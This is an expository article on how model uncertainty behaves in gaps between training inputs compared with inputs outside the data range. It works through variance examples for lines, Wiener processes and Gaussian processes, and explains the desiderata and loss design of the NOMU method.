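# Uncertainty in the gaps between training inputs: out-of-sample versus out-of-distribution

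## What separates a gap inside the data from the region outside it?

A regression model learns a function from examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a machine's settings, with an output, such as the machine's yield at those settings. The trained model then predicts the output at inputs nobody has tried. Many methods attach an uncertainty to every prediction, usually a standard deviation or an interval. People use this uncertainty to decide whether to trust a prediction and, in some applications, where to measure next, so it matters where the uncertainty is large or small.

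An input can lie beyond the range of the training data, or it can lie in a gap between training inputs. The second case is less familiar. Some researchers call the first "out-of-distribution" and the second "out-of-sample", while others call both out-of-distribution. The disagreement is partly about words, but it obscures a difference between the two cases in what more data can do.

Uncertainty in a prediction has two ingredients. *Data noise*, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is random variation in the output at a fixed input. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler: the readings scatter, and taking more of them does not make the ruler any better. *Model uncertainty*, also called epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about the true function, and more data can reduce it. Heiss, Weissteiner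 and colleagues (2022), in *NOMU*, define it in Bayesian terms. Start with a prior, a probability distribution over the functions that might be the true one. Update it on the training data. The model uncertainty at an input x, written σ_f(x), is the standard deviation of the function's value at x under the updated distribution. If the noise is independent of the function, the variances add:

variance of the output at x = σ_f(x)² + σ_n(x)²,

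where σ_n(x) is the standard deviation of the noise. The border between the two terms is less firm than the formula suggests. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, point out that what one model treats as irreducible noise a richer model can sometimes explain; a die roll is random only to a model that ignores the mechanics of the throw.

To remove that complication, suppose a model has two training examples with noiseless outputs, at inputs −1 and 1. The function's value is known at those two inputs, and Heiss and colleagues prove that model uncertainty there is zero for any prior that does not contradict the data. We can then compare predictions at 0, between the training inputs, and at 2, outside them.

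The inputs 0 and 2 are both at distance 1 from the nearest training input, so this distance doesn't distinguish them, even though 0 has training inputs on both sides and 2 has them on only one. Distance to the interval from −1 to 1 does distinguish them, but it is zero at 0, just as it is at a training input. Heiss and colleagues consider both measures inappropriate and ask for a compromise in which an input counts as closer to the data when training inputs surround it.

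The *training distribution* is the distribution that produces the training inputs. Its *support* is the region where it can produce them. More precisely, an input belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has a positive probability of receiving a training input. The definition uses neighbourhoods because a continuous distribution gives every single point probability zero. The *data range* is the region that the training inputs span, which in the example is the interval from −1 to 1. With several input variables, it can be the smallest box around the training inputs or their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them. The choice matters more as the number of variables grows. A *gap* is a region inside the data range that contains no training inputs, so 0 lies in a gap. A *far input* lies well outside the data range, such as 2 in a mild case or 20 in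 an extreme one.

Anyone who has the training set can compute the data range, but the support is a property of the process that generated the training set. A finite sample gives only indirect evidence of the support.

### Two readings of "no training mass"

The phrase "no training mass at 0" is ambiguous. It can refer to the finite sample, which puts half its mass on −1, half on 1 and none anywhere else. In that sense, there is also no mass at 0.999 or at any other input outside the sample, which includes nearly every input anyone would want a prediction for.

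The phrase can also mean that the training distribution gives zero probability to a whole region around 0. That is a much stronger claim, and two training inputs cannot establish it.

The same two training inputs, one near −1 and one near 1, could have arisen in two ways. An experimenter may have drawn both uniformly from the interval between −1.2 and 1.2 and happened to get values near the ends. Zero then lies in the support of the training distribution, and the gap is a *sampling gap*, which more data would fill. Alternatively, the instrument may have two operating modes, one producing inputs within 0.1 of −1 and the other within 0.1 of 1. The training distribution then gives the stretch from −0.9 to 0.9 zero probability, so the gap is a *hole in the support*, which more data of the same kind would never fill. Because the training set is identical in both cases, telling them apart requires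 knowing something about how the inputs were produced.

The same ambiguity exists outside the data range. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the support is the entire number line, and about one draw in 44 lands above 2, so a larger sample could cover an input of 2. If the inputs are uniform between −1.2 and 1.2, no sample will ever include that input. Under the normal distribution, an input of 20 is technically in the support too, though no real dataset will contain one, so support is a crude criterion for distributions with long tails. Whether an input lies inside the data range therefore does not determine whether it is in the support.

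### One gap, several names

Heiss and colleagues use the range of the training data to separate gaps from the region outside. They use "out-of-distribution" only for inputs far away from the training data, and "out-of-sample" for new inputs that match no training input but "come from the same range", including those in gaps. They need the second term because their training loss is meant to produce uncertainty at such inputs. By these definitions, 0 is out-of-sample, and an input well beyond 1 is out-of-distribution.

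Three years earlier, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) studied the gap case in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*. Although they call it "in-between" uncertainty in the title, in the abstract they describe the danger as overconfidence on out-of-distribution data. To build their test sets, they sort a dataset by one input variable, remove the middle third for testing and train on the outer two thirds. Every test input therefore lies between training inputs, at least along that variable.

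The construction shows why both usages are defensible.

Deleting the middle third changes the training distribution. The full dataset covers that region, but the distribution that produces the training set after the deletion does not. A test input from the middle third is therefore outside the training distribution, so the label used by Foong and colleagues (2019), "out-of-distribution", fits. The input also lies within the range of the data along the sorted variable, so "out-of-sample" fits too. Heiss and colleagues (2022) used that term for the same test inputs when they ran their own method on these splits.

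Heiss and colleagues use the word "gap" in two senses. They first say that model uncertainty should rise in gaps between training inputs, which include both sampling gaps and holes. Later they prove that their model uncertainty vanishes as the data grow, but only in the support and "not in the gaps". Here "gaps" can only mean holes, since a sampling gap is part of the support.

More recent work has not settled on a vocabulary. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) divides model uncertainty into "in-training" uncertainty, where the model interpolates across holes in the data, and "out-of-training" uncertainty, in regions that the training data do not bound. Their example is a sine curve with training inputs between 0 and 10, sparse between 4 and 6. The uncertainty peaks in the middle of the sparse stretch,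 because the model has to pass through the points at 4 and 6. Below 0 and above 10 the model has no such constraint, and the uncertainty grows until it covers the whole range of outputs. The division depends on the range of the data, so a "hole" can be either a sampling gap or a hole in the support.

Haußmann and colleagues sort uncertainty by what would reduce it. Finite-sample uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, but uncertainty from domain shift, under which they place out-of-distribution inputs, does not shrink with more data from the original domain. By that criterion, a sampling gap and a hole in the support belong to different categories even if they are adjacent within the data range, and the hole is grouped with inputs far from the data. Their formula fits a hole less well than their description does, because it measures domain shift as the distance between two conditional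 distributions of the output given the input, one for training and one for use. If the same function holds everywhere, that distance is zero, even though the model has no data in the hole.

Valdenegro-Toro lists "training gaps" among the causes of model uncertainty and counts inputs from these gaps as out-of-distribution. For example, if a training set of cats and dogs lacks certain breeds, pictures of those breeds are out-of-distribution. In the same notes, Valdenegro-Toro equates detecting out-of-distribution inputs with distinguishing extrapolation from interpolation. These statements conflict when a missing breed's features fall between those of breeds in the training set, because the input is out-of-distribution but the prediction is interpolation in the geometric sense.

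### What more data does to a gap

The difference between a sampling gap and a hole shows up in simple arithmetic. Place n inputs uniformly at random on an interval of length 1. They cut it into n + 1 pieces, whose average length is 1/(n + 1), a formula that *A Spacing Estimator* (2026) derives by integration. The largest piece is longer. Pinelis (2019), in *Order statistics on the spacings between order statistics for the uniform distribution*, works out its expected length, which is

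H(n + 1)/(n + 1), where H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

The formula holds because the n + 1 pieces behave like n + 1 independent exponential waiting times, each divided by their total. *On the weak limit law of the maximal uniform k-spacing* (2015) also relies on this representation. The waiting times are like the lives of n + 1 light bulbs that last 1 unit on average and do not age. The first failure comes after 1/(n + 1) on average, the next after a further 1/n, and so on until the last bulb, which takes another 1. These times add up to H(n + 1), so that is the average longest life. The total of all the lives averages n + 1, and because each bulb's share of the total is independent of the total, the largest share averages H(n + 1)/(n + 1).

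For comparison, suppose the training distribution has a hole of width 0.3 in the middle of the interval and is uniform on the remaining 0.7. The nearest training input on each side lies about 0.7/(n + 1) from the edge of the hole on average, so the expected gap between these two inputs is about 0.3 + 1.4/(n + 1).

| Training inputs | Average piece, no hole | Largest piece, no hole | Visible gap around a hole of 0.3 |
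|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.051 | 0.314 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0075 | 0.301 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00098 | 0.3001 |

Two of the n + 1 pieces lie between the outermost inputs and the ends of the interval. They are inside the support but outside the data range, so strictly they are not gaps. Leaving them out changes H(n + 1) to H(n − 1), but the result is still 0.051 for 100 inputs and 0.0075 for 1,000.

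An empty stretch of 0.3 is unremarkable with ten inputs, because a uniform sample of that size leaves at least one gap that wide about 30% of the time. With 100 inputs the probability is at most 101 × 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100 trillion, so a gap that wide is overwhelming evidence that the inputs are not uniform. It is weaker evidence of a true hole, because the training distribution may just be thin there. If a stretch receives one input in a thousand on average, a sample of 100 has no inputs there 90% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 still has none 37% of the time. Such a stretch is by definition a sampling gap, but for most practical purposes it behaves like a hole until the dataset is very large.

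Model uncertainty at a point depends on whether training inputs can fall near it. Heiss and colleagues require it to vanish at every input in the support as the number of training inputs tends to infinity, because training inputs eventually fall in every neighbourhood of such an input. The decline need not be steady, since a new observation can show that the function is rougher than it seemed, and a method that learns from this may raise its uncertainty nearby. In the example with inputs at −1 and 1, further draws from the uniform distribution land ever closer to 0 and settle the function's value there. Under the two-mode instrument, the nearest training input is still at least 0.9 away from 0 after a million further draws. The uncertainty at 0 therefore remains unless the prior ties the function's value there to its values near −1 and 1. Removing it takes a measurement inside the hole, which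 the instrument will not produce in either mode.

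## Should uncertainty rise in a gap?

Whether uncertainty should rise in a gap depends on which functions the modeller considers possible before seeing the data. The usual advice is that it should. Valdenegro-Toro states as a general property that model uncertainty is low where training inputs are dense and should increase where they are sparse, and a gap contains none. Many models behave this way, but when the model is a straight line, uncertainty falls in the gap.

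Model uncertainty at an input measures how much the functions that fit the data differ there. Grogan and colleagues stress that the assumed model structure limits these differences as much as the data do. A gap contains no training points to rule out differing functions, but the assumed class may not contain any functions that fit the data and still differ in the gap.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give an extreme case. Their class contains just two functions, g and h, which differ at every input, and the data come from g. Once the data rule out h, only g is left, so no uncertainty remains at the training inputs, in the gaps between them or far from them, regardless of where the training inputs are.

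Three less artificial models fall between that extreme and the usual advice. Each has data at −1 and 1, and the inputs to compare are again 0, in the gap, and 2, outside the data range.

### The straight line

Suppose an experimenter measures five outputs at input −1 and five at input 1, each with independent noise of variance σ². The least-squares line passes through the average output on the left, m₋, and the average output on the right, m₊, so its height at input x is

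f̂(x) = ((1 − x)/2) · m₋ + ((1 + x)/2) · m₊.

Each average has variance σ²/5, and the two are independent. Squaring the weights and adding gives

variance of f̂(x) = 0.1 · (1 + x²) · σ².

That is 0.1σ² at 0, 0.2σ² at the data and 0.5σ² at 2, so the prediction is most certain in the middle of the gap. The prediction at 0 is the average of all ten outputs, while the prediction at 1 uses only the five outputs measured there. At 2, the prediction weights the two averages by −0.5 and 1.5, which magnifies their errors.

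A Bayesian who puts a flat prior on the intercept and the slope gets the same variance. Without noise, only one line passes through the two points, so the variance is zero everywhere. More generally, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that exact Bayesian linear regression has a convex variance. The variance curve never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, so the variance in a gap can't exceed the larger of the variances on the two sides. Approximate inference can also produce a convex variance where the exact variance is not convex, but that is an error rather than a consequence of the prior.

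A small change to the class reverses the result. Let the function have an unknown bend:

f(x) = a + bx + c(x² − 1).

The last term is zero at −1 and at 1, so the ten measurements carry no information about c. If the prior for c has mean 0 and variance τ², independent of a and b, the variance becomes

0.1 · (1 + x²) · σ² + τ² · (x² − 1)².

The variance at the data is still 0.2σ², but at 0 it is now 0.1σ² + τ². Predictions are more uncertain in the gap than at the data once τ exceeds about 0.32σ, which is a modest bend. At 2, the bend adds 9τ² to the variance.

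A model can also end up as confident as the straight line by accident. Some methods save computation by approximating a flexible model with an adjustable weighted sum of a fixed number of basis functions. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) warns that these basis functions then determine the uncertainty, which can cause "variance starvation", a systematic underestimate of uncertainty away from the data. The straight line is such a model, with two basis functions, a constant and x.

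### Rough functions and smooth ones

A Wiener process is the standard mathematical model of Brownian motion. Its path moves by independent random steps, and the change over any interval has a variance equal to the interval's length. Suppose we observe such a path without noise at −1 and 1. The value at 2 equals the value at 1 plus a change of variance 1, so its variance is 1. We have two estimates of the value at 0, one from each side, each with an error of variance 1. Because the errors are independent, averaging the estimates halves the variance to 0.5. In general, the variance is (1 − x²)/2 inside the gap and x − 1 to the right of it.

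A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel specifies the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice, for inputs a distance d apart, is

k = exp(−d²/2l²).

The length scale l sets how quickly the function can change. Values a distance l apart have a correlation of 0.61, and values 2l apart have a correlation of 0.14. The prior variance is 1 everywhere, and the training data remove part of it. For noiseless training inputs at −1 and 1, the variance that remains at 0 is

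1 − 2s²/(1 + r),

where s = exp(−1/2l²) is the correlation between 0 and each training input, and r = exp(−2/l²) is the correlation between the two training inputs. The r in the denominator is there because similar training inputs partly repeat each other's information, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains. With l = 1, s² is 0.368 and r is 0.135, which leaves a variance of 0.35. The same calculation at 2, where one correlation is much weaker, leaves 0.63. With l = 4, the variance at 0 is only about 0.002.

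| Model | Variance at 0 (gap) | At 1 (data) | At 2 | At 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, in units of σ² | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40.1 |
| Straight line, no noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiener process | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Gaussian process, l = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian process, l = 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian process, l = 4 | 0.0019 | 0 | 0.015 | 1.00 |

The scales differ between models, so comparisons are useful mainly within a row, except among the three Gaussian processes, which share a prior variance of 1. Among those three, uncertainty rises less in the gap when the process is smoother. Increasing l from 1 to 4 cuts the variance there by a factor of 180. The effect of the gap's width also depends on smoothness. Doubling the width doubles the variance in the middle for the Wiener process, but multiplies it by about 16 for the Gaussian process, as long as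 the gap remains narrow compared with l.

When the gap is several length scales wide, the training data barely constrain the prediction in the middle. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) uses the l = 1 kernel with training inputs at −2 and 2 and a little noise. The formula, adjusted for that noise, gives a variance of 0.96 at 0, nearly the full prior variance. The true function is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve through zero, and by symmetry the model's prediction at 0 is exactly right. The large uncertainty is still correct given the prior, because other functions that fit the two points equally well have very different values at 0.

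A very smooth Gaussian process observed at two inputs behaves like a straight line with a small bend of unknown size. With l = 4, the variance at 2 is 7.7 times the variance at 0. The ratio tends to 9 as l grows, which is the ratio that the unknown bend produced.

Distance to the nearest training input is a poor guide to uncertainty in most of these models. The distance is 1 at both 0 and 2, but the variance at 2 is twice as large for the Wiener process and five times as large for the noisy line, because 0 has data on both sides and 2 has data on only one. But in a Wiener process the middle of a gap of width w has variance w/4, so the middle of a gap of width 8 is more uncertain than an input 1 unit outside the data. And when the function is very rough (l = 0.5 in the table), the data reduce the variance only slightly at either input, so 0 and 2 are almost equally uncertain.

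For some classes of functions, uncertainty can depend only on the distance to the nearest training input. Heiss and colleagues define worst-case bounds as the highest and lowest values at each input among all functions in a class that pass through the training points. If the class contains every function whose slope stays between −L and L, and the training outputs are 0 at both −1 and 1, then the bounds are −L and L both at 0, inside the gap, and at 2, outside it, because each is a distance of 1 from the nearest training input. In the Wiener process, a second training input on the far side of the gap reduces the average disagreement, but here it doesn't rule out the extreme values.

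If the outputs are instead −L and L, the function must climb at its maximum slope all the way across the gap, so only one path is possible. The uncertainty at 0 is then zero, while at 2 the function can still differ from L by up to L in either direction. In this class, the uncertainty in a gap depends on the outputs at its edges as well as its width.

### Who chooses the smoothness?

Because the uncertainty in a gap depends heavily on l, it would help to determine l from the data. A standard tool for this is the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the prior assigns to the observed outputs. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) argues that a kernel with a larger marginal likelihood gives a better estimate of model uncertainty, because the functions with high posterior weight then fit the data better.

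With few data, the marginal likelihood is only weak evidence for one kernel over another. Suppose the outputs at −1 and 1 are 0.5 and 0.6. Their similarity favours the smoother kernel, but the marginal likelihood for l = 4 is only 2.3 times that for l = 1, while the variance in the gap is 180 times larger for l = 1. A modeller who initially thought the two kernels equally likely would now give l = 4 a probability of about 70%. Averaging over both kernels gives a variance of 0.11 at 0, nearly all of it from the rougher one. So even when a function is probably smooth, the possibility that it is rough can account for most of the uncertainty in a gap.

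D'Angelo and Henning argue that generalising well trades off against having high uncertainty away from the data, since prior knowledge that improves generalisation can also remove uncertainty at unfamiliar inputs. The straight line shows that this uncertainty can be removed even where the prediction is badly wrong. Suppose the true function is x² and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Both clusters average about 1, so the fitted line is nearly flat and predicts about 1 at input 0, where the truth is 0. The line's standard deviation there is 0.03, so the prediction is wrong by about 32 standard deviations. The training data give no sign of this error, because a line can pass through any two averages perfectly.

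The best argument for letting uncertainty rise in gaps by default seems to be that wrongly excluding a bend is worse than wrongly allowing for one. Allowing for a bend that isn't there makes the intervals too wide and may waste some measurements, while excluding a real one produces a confident error that the modeller cannot detect from the training data. Knowledge of the process can still override this default.

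### Five requirements

Heiss and colleagues propose such a default in the form of five desiderata, properties that they want any estimate of model uncertainty to have:

- D1, non-negativity: the upper bound never falls below the prediction, and the lower bound never rises above it.
- D2, in-sample: without data noise, the uncertainty is zero at every training input.
- D3, out-of-sample: the uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training inputs, in gaps as well as outside the data range.
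- D4, metric learning: the distance in D3 gives more weight to features that predict the output well on the training data.
- D5, vanishing: the uncertainty tends to zero throughout the support as the training set grows.

D1 and D2 hold for every prior that does not contradict the data. D3 has a different status. It depends on what "distance from the training inputs" means, and Heiss and colleagues leave that vague on purpose. They want properties that almost all reasonable priors share, without committing to one prior. In an appendix they spell out four consequences for noiseless data:

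1. Very close to a training input that many others surround, there is very little uncertainty.
2. Extrapolation typically carries more uncertainty than interpolation.
3. Far outside the convex hull of the training inputs, uncertainty is very high.
4. Inside the convex hull, uncertainty is also high within big gaps.

The Wiener process and the Gaussian process with l = 1 fit this description well. With l = 4, the variance at 0 rises above zero but is so low that calling it "high" would be odd. Whether a gap is big depends on the length scale, so the fourth property already contains an assumption about smoothness.

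The straight line is an exception. With noise, it is more uncertain when extrapolating than when interpolating, and very uncertain at far inputs, but it is most certain in the gap. Without noise, arguably the case the four properties concern, its variance is zero everywhere, so the second and third properties fail as well. Heiss and colleagues also mention that for a Gaussian process one could define the distance as the posterior standard deviation itself. With that definition, D3 is trivially true for any model, including the straight line.

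A strong known trend causes a similar conflict without determining the function's form. Suppose a process engineer knows that the output never decreases as the input rises, and measures 0.5 at −1 and 0.6 at 1. The function must lie between 0.5 and 0.6 everywhere in the gap. The same would be true if the measurements were 100 units apart, so a wider gap doesn't raise the upper limit on the uncertainty. To the right of the data, the engineer knows only that the output is at least 0.6.

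D3 is therefore reasonable for someone with only a generic expectation of smoothness, but wrong as a universal requirement. People often use neural networks without a specific belief about the function, and the evidence is mixed on whether the networks come with a generic prior of this kind. Foong, Burt and colleagues gave a network with one hidden layer two separate clusters of inputs and computed its posterior with two reference methods, a careful sampling procedure and the Gaussian process that the network becomes as its width tends to infinity. The two methods nearly agreed, and both gave markedly more variance between the clusters than near them. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) reports a less favourable case, with training data on two circles. Of the kernels it compares, including several that network architectures induce, only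 the squared-exponential kernel used above gave enough uncertainty between the circles and at their centre to pick out unfamiliar inputs. Both the architecture and the shape of the data evidently matter.

D4 makes uncertainty in a gap depend on how the inputs affect the output, as well as on the distance between them. In Heiss and colleagues' example of recognising facial expressions, a photograph with a new background colour may be far from every training photograph pixel by pixel, but a model should be more uncertain about one with unfamiliar eyes and mouth. Their simpler example has 16 training inputs on a regular four-by-four grid. The output is −1 where the first input variable is negative and 1 elsewhere, and the second variable has no effect. The empty squares between grid points are all the same size. Under D4, uncertainty should be higher in the squares where the output jumps, and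 should grow faster along the first variable than along the second. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel that treats both variables alike can't do this, because its variance depends only on where the training inputs are. Heiss and colleagues don't consider D4 necessary for every application.

D5 covers only the support, and Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that it can fail completely without this restriction. Young's example has two possible inputs, A and B, and all training inputs are A. A hidden fair coin decides the output at B, while the outputs at A are independent coin flips. The uncertainty at B therefore stays at one bit however much data is collected at A, although a single observation at B would remove it. In a noisy version, Young lets a small share η of the training inputs fall at B. The uncertainty then declines, but a sample of n inputs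 barely reduces it unless η is at least about 1/n.

Holes in the support can behave like B, but whether they do again depends on the class of functions. Young's prior makes the output at B independent of everything at A. If the function is a straight line, its values at −1 and 1 determine its value at 0. With n measurements split evenly between −1 and 1, the line's variance at 0 is σ²/n, which tends to zero as n grows, even if the instrument can never produce an input near 0. D5 permits this because it sets no minimum for uncertainty outside the support.

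### Gaps between classes

In classification, the model predicts a probability for each possible label. A gap may separate two clusters with the same label or with different labels, which makes a large difference to whether uncertainty should rise there.

Suppose a laboratory heats electronic components and records whether they fail, and all components fail above the same threshold temperature and survive below it. In one dataset, every component tested between 100 and 110 °C or between 130 and 140 °C fails. The threshold must lie below 100 °C, so a component at 120 °C will certainly fail, even though nobody has tested one at that temperature. In another dataset, components survive at temperatures up to 60 °C and fail from 100 °C upwards, so the threshold lies somewhere in the gap. If every position in the gap is equally likely, a component at 80 °C has a 50% chance of failing, which is the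 greatest possible uncertainty with two labels. All of this uncertainty is model uncertainty, because knowing the threshold would remove it.

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues use a similar example for inputs far from the training data in *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the uncertainty of classifiers. Their training temperatures run from 10 to 120 °C, and every component above 100 °C fails. A component at 500 °C is far from the data, yet we can be rather sure that it will fail too. They then consider a dataset with a clear trend towards one label in some direction, but no background knowledge about the cause. Far out in that direction, they would estimate uncertainty between the minimum and the maximum, since many trends continue and some do not. At the same distance perpendicular to the trend, they would estimate more uncertainty.

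They conclude that the 2022 desiderata should not apply directly to epistemic uncertainty in classification. They hypothesize that the desiderata better suit the diversity of *logits*. A logit is the number that a classifier converts into a probability. With two labels, a logit z gives the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so 0 corresponds to 50%, and large positive or negative values correspond to near certainty. Logit diversity is the disagreement among the logits of several models trained on the same task.

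Because of the conversion from logits to probabilities, models can disagree more in their logits while disagreeing less in their probabilities. Take two models whose logits are x and 2x. At x = 1, the logits are 1 and 2, and the probabilities are 73% and 88%. At x = 5, the logits are 5 and 10, five times as far apart, but the probabilities are 99.3% and 99.995%. Heiss and colleagues show the same pattern in an ensemble of trained networks, where the logits become more diverse away from the data while the probabilities become less diverse.

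The same thing can happen in a gap. Suppose two models' logits differ by 4. Between two clusters of the same class, the logits might be 4 and 8, which give probabilities of 98.2% and 99.97%. Between clusters of different classes, where the models place the boundary differently, they might be −2 and 2, which give 12% and 88%. D3 would require raised uncertainty in both gaps, and the difference in logits meets that requirement. The probabilities differ substantially only in the second gap, where the label is in doubt.

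When models agree on the probabilities, that is not always good evidence that the label is reliable. In networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, the logits tend to continue their trend almost linearly beyond the training data. The probabilities therefore approach 0 or 1 far from the data, and Heiss and colleagues caution in *JUCAL* against treating this as reliable knowledge. If the models' probabilities agree at such an input but their logits differ widely, the models agree on the label but not on how the trend continues.

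## How does a loss raise uncertainty in gaps?

In the examples so far, the uncertainty in a gap followed from a prior over functions. Calculating uncertainty this way is very hard for a large neural network. An alternative is to train a network to output the uncertainty directly. The training set contains no correct uncertainties to learn from, so the loss has to reward a general pattern of low uncertainty at the training inputs and high uncertainty elsewhere. Heiss and colleagues designed such a method, NOMU (neural optimization-based model uncertainty), to satisfy their five desiderata.

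### Two networks and a readout map

NOMU has two networks that take the same input. One outputs the prediction f̂(x), and the other outputs the raw uncertainty r(x). The uncertainty network also receives the last hidden layer of the prediction network, so it can reuse the features that matter for the prediction. This connection is one-way, so training the uncertainty network doesn't change the prediction. Anyone with the original training data can therefore add an uncertainty network to an existing prediction network.

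After training, a readout map converts r(x) into a standard deviation:

σ(x) = M · (1 − exp(−(max(0, r(x)) + m)/M)).

Here m is the lower limit on σ and M is the upper limit. In their one-dimensional experiments, where outputs range from −1 to 1, Heiss and colleagues set m to 0.001 and M to 2. A raw uncertainty of zero or less then gives σ = 0.001, while raw values of 0.1, 1 and 10 give 0.098, 0.79 and 1.99. M limits the uncertainty far from the data, as the prior variance does in a Gaussian process. The interval around a prediction is f̂(x) plus or minus σ(x) times a calibration constant, which is chosen to give the intervals the right width on held-out data.

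### The loss

Training minimises the sum of four terms:

- the squared error, Σ (f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², over the training examples
- the training penalty, A · Σ r(xᵢ)², over the training inputs
- the out-of-sample term, B times the average of exp(−c · r(x)) over the whole input domain
- the weight penalty, λ times the sum of the squared network weights.

The usual settings are A = 0.1, B = 0.01, c = 30 and λ = 10⁻⁸. The squared error trains the prediction, as in ordinary regression. The training penalty pulls the raw uncertainty towards zero at the training inputs, while the out-of-sample term pushes it up across the domain.

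A computer can't evaluate the average over the domain exactly, so NOMU estimates it from auxiliary inputs drawn uniformly from the domain. These inputs need no labels because the exponential depends only on r. Heiss and colleagues use 128 auxiliary inputs in one dimension and 256 in two, and draw new ones at every training step. In one dimension, a fixed grid gave similar results.

The exponential makes the upward push depend strongly on r. At r = 0.1 the push is only 5% as strong as at zero, and at r = −0.1 it is 20 times as strong. This steep rise below zero keeps the curve r(x) from dipping below zero between two training inputs that are close together. If there are wide empty stretches on either side of the pair, r(x) rises in both stretches and has to come down to zero at the two inputs. If only smoothness and a constant push mattered, the curve would continue down past zero between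 them, because turning sharply would increase the loss more than the dip would. With the exponential, the dip would increase the loss more, so the curve levels off at each training input instead.

### One cell at a time

A simplified example shows the balance between the training penalty and the out-of-sample term. Divide the domain into ten equal cells and let r take a single value in each, independently of the other cells. For a cell with n training inputs, the terms involving r are

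0.1 · n · r² + 0.01 · 0.1 · exp(−30r).

Setting the derivative to zero gives n · r = 0.15 · exp(−30r).

| Training inputs in the cell | Raw uncertainty r | σ after the readout map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | grows without limit | 2 (the ceiling) |
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.0024 |

An empty cell has no training penalty, so nothing stops r from rising until σ reaches the ceiling. A single training input reduces σ by a factor of 47.

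This difference is far too abrupt for most purposes. An input in an empty cell would have the maximum uncertainty, however close it was to a training input in the next cell. Smaller cells would make the problem worse. In the limit, uncertainty would be minimal only at the training inputs and maximal everywhere else, even at 0.999 when there is a training input at 1.

### Why the uncertainty grows smoothly

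Regularisation, which favours simple functions during training, prevents these jumps. Heiss and colleagues note that for one particular kind of network, penalising the squared weights is equivalent to penalising the function's squared second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends. r has to bend to leave zero at one training input and return to zero at the next. Reaching a given height takes sharper bends in a narrow gap than in a wide one, so r can rise higher in wide gaps.

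The shape of the hump can be worked out if we replace the exponential with two simpler rules: a constant upward push, and a ban on r falling below zero where there are auxiliary inputs. With a penalty on squared curvature, the best r has a constant fourth derivative K between training inputs, like an elastic beam under a uniform load. K is larger when the push is stronger or the curvature penalty weaker. For training inputs at −1 and 1, the solution in the gap is

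r(x) = K · (1 − x²)²/24.

The curve is flat at both training inputs and highest at 0. In a gap of width w, its peak is K · w⁴/384, so doubling the width makes the peak 16 times as high. This holds only while r is well below 1/30. At larger r, the actual exponential push weakens and the peak grows more slowly with width. Doubling a narrow gap multiplies the standard deviation by about 4 under the smooth Gaussian process discussed earlier, and by 1.4 under the Wiener process. NOMU also gives wider gaps more uncertainty, but the loss and the regularisation determine how fast it grows, and the rate need not match either prior.

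In practice, the curve stays smooth mainly because the number of training steps is limited. Heiss and colleagues report that the explicit weight penalty is almost negligible at their usual settings. Training for longer could therefore change the uncertainty in a gap even though the data stay the same, which is a drawback because the uncertainty is meant to describe what the data leave unknown.

A limit on the weights also explains why the uncertainty vanishes where data accumulate. It limits how steep r can be, so if r stayed at some value ε at an input, it would stay above ε/2 in a small neighbourhood. Each training input in that neighbourhood would add at least a fixed amount to the training penalty. With enough of them, the total would exceed the loss of a network that outputs zero everywhere, so the network with the high r could not be optimal. Heiss and colleagues use this argument to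 prove their fifth desideratum, which covers sampling gaps but not holes in the support.

### Outside the domain

The auxiliary inputs come from a bounded domain, usually a box. Outside it, no loss term directly constrains r, so the uncertainty there depends on how the network extrapolates.

The beam model shows how much the choice of box matters. Take training inputs at −1 and 1 again, and assume r continues straight outside the box, which requires no further bending. The table gives the raw uncertainty relative to its value at 0.

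| Box for the auxiliary inputs | At 0 (gap) | At 2 | At 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 | below zero | below zero |
| −1.1 to 1.1 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| −3 to 3 | 1 | 17 | 592 |

If the box ends exactly at the outermost training inputs, r is decreasing when it reaches zero at the edge, so it becomes negative beyond the data. The readout map converts every negative value to the floor. The model is then uncertain in the gap but maximally confident about every input beyond the data. With a slightly larger box, r turns upwards at the edge, but only weakly. With the largest box, the input at 2 lies among the auxiliary inputs, and the model is far more uncertain there than in the gap. The readout map limits how large σ can become.

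A real network won't reproduce these ratios, because the exponential push is not constant and regularisation acts on the weights. But the dependence on the box follows from the loss. An out-of-sample term targets gaps because its auxiliary inputs lie in the data range. If the box extends well beyond the data, the same formula also raises uncertainty outside that range, so it partly acts as an out-of-distribution term.

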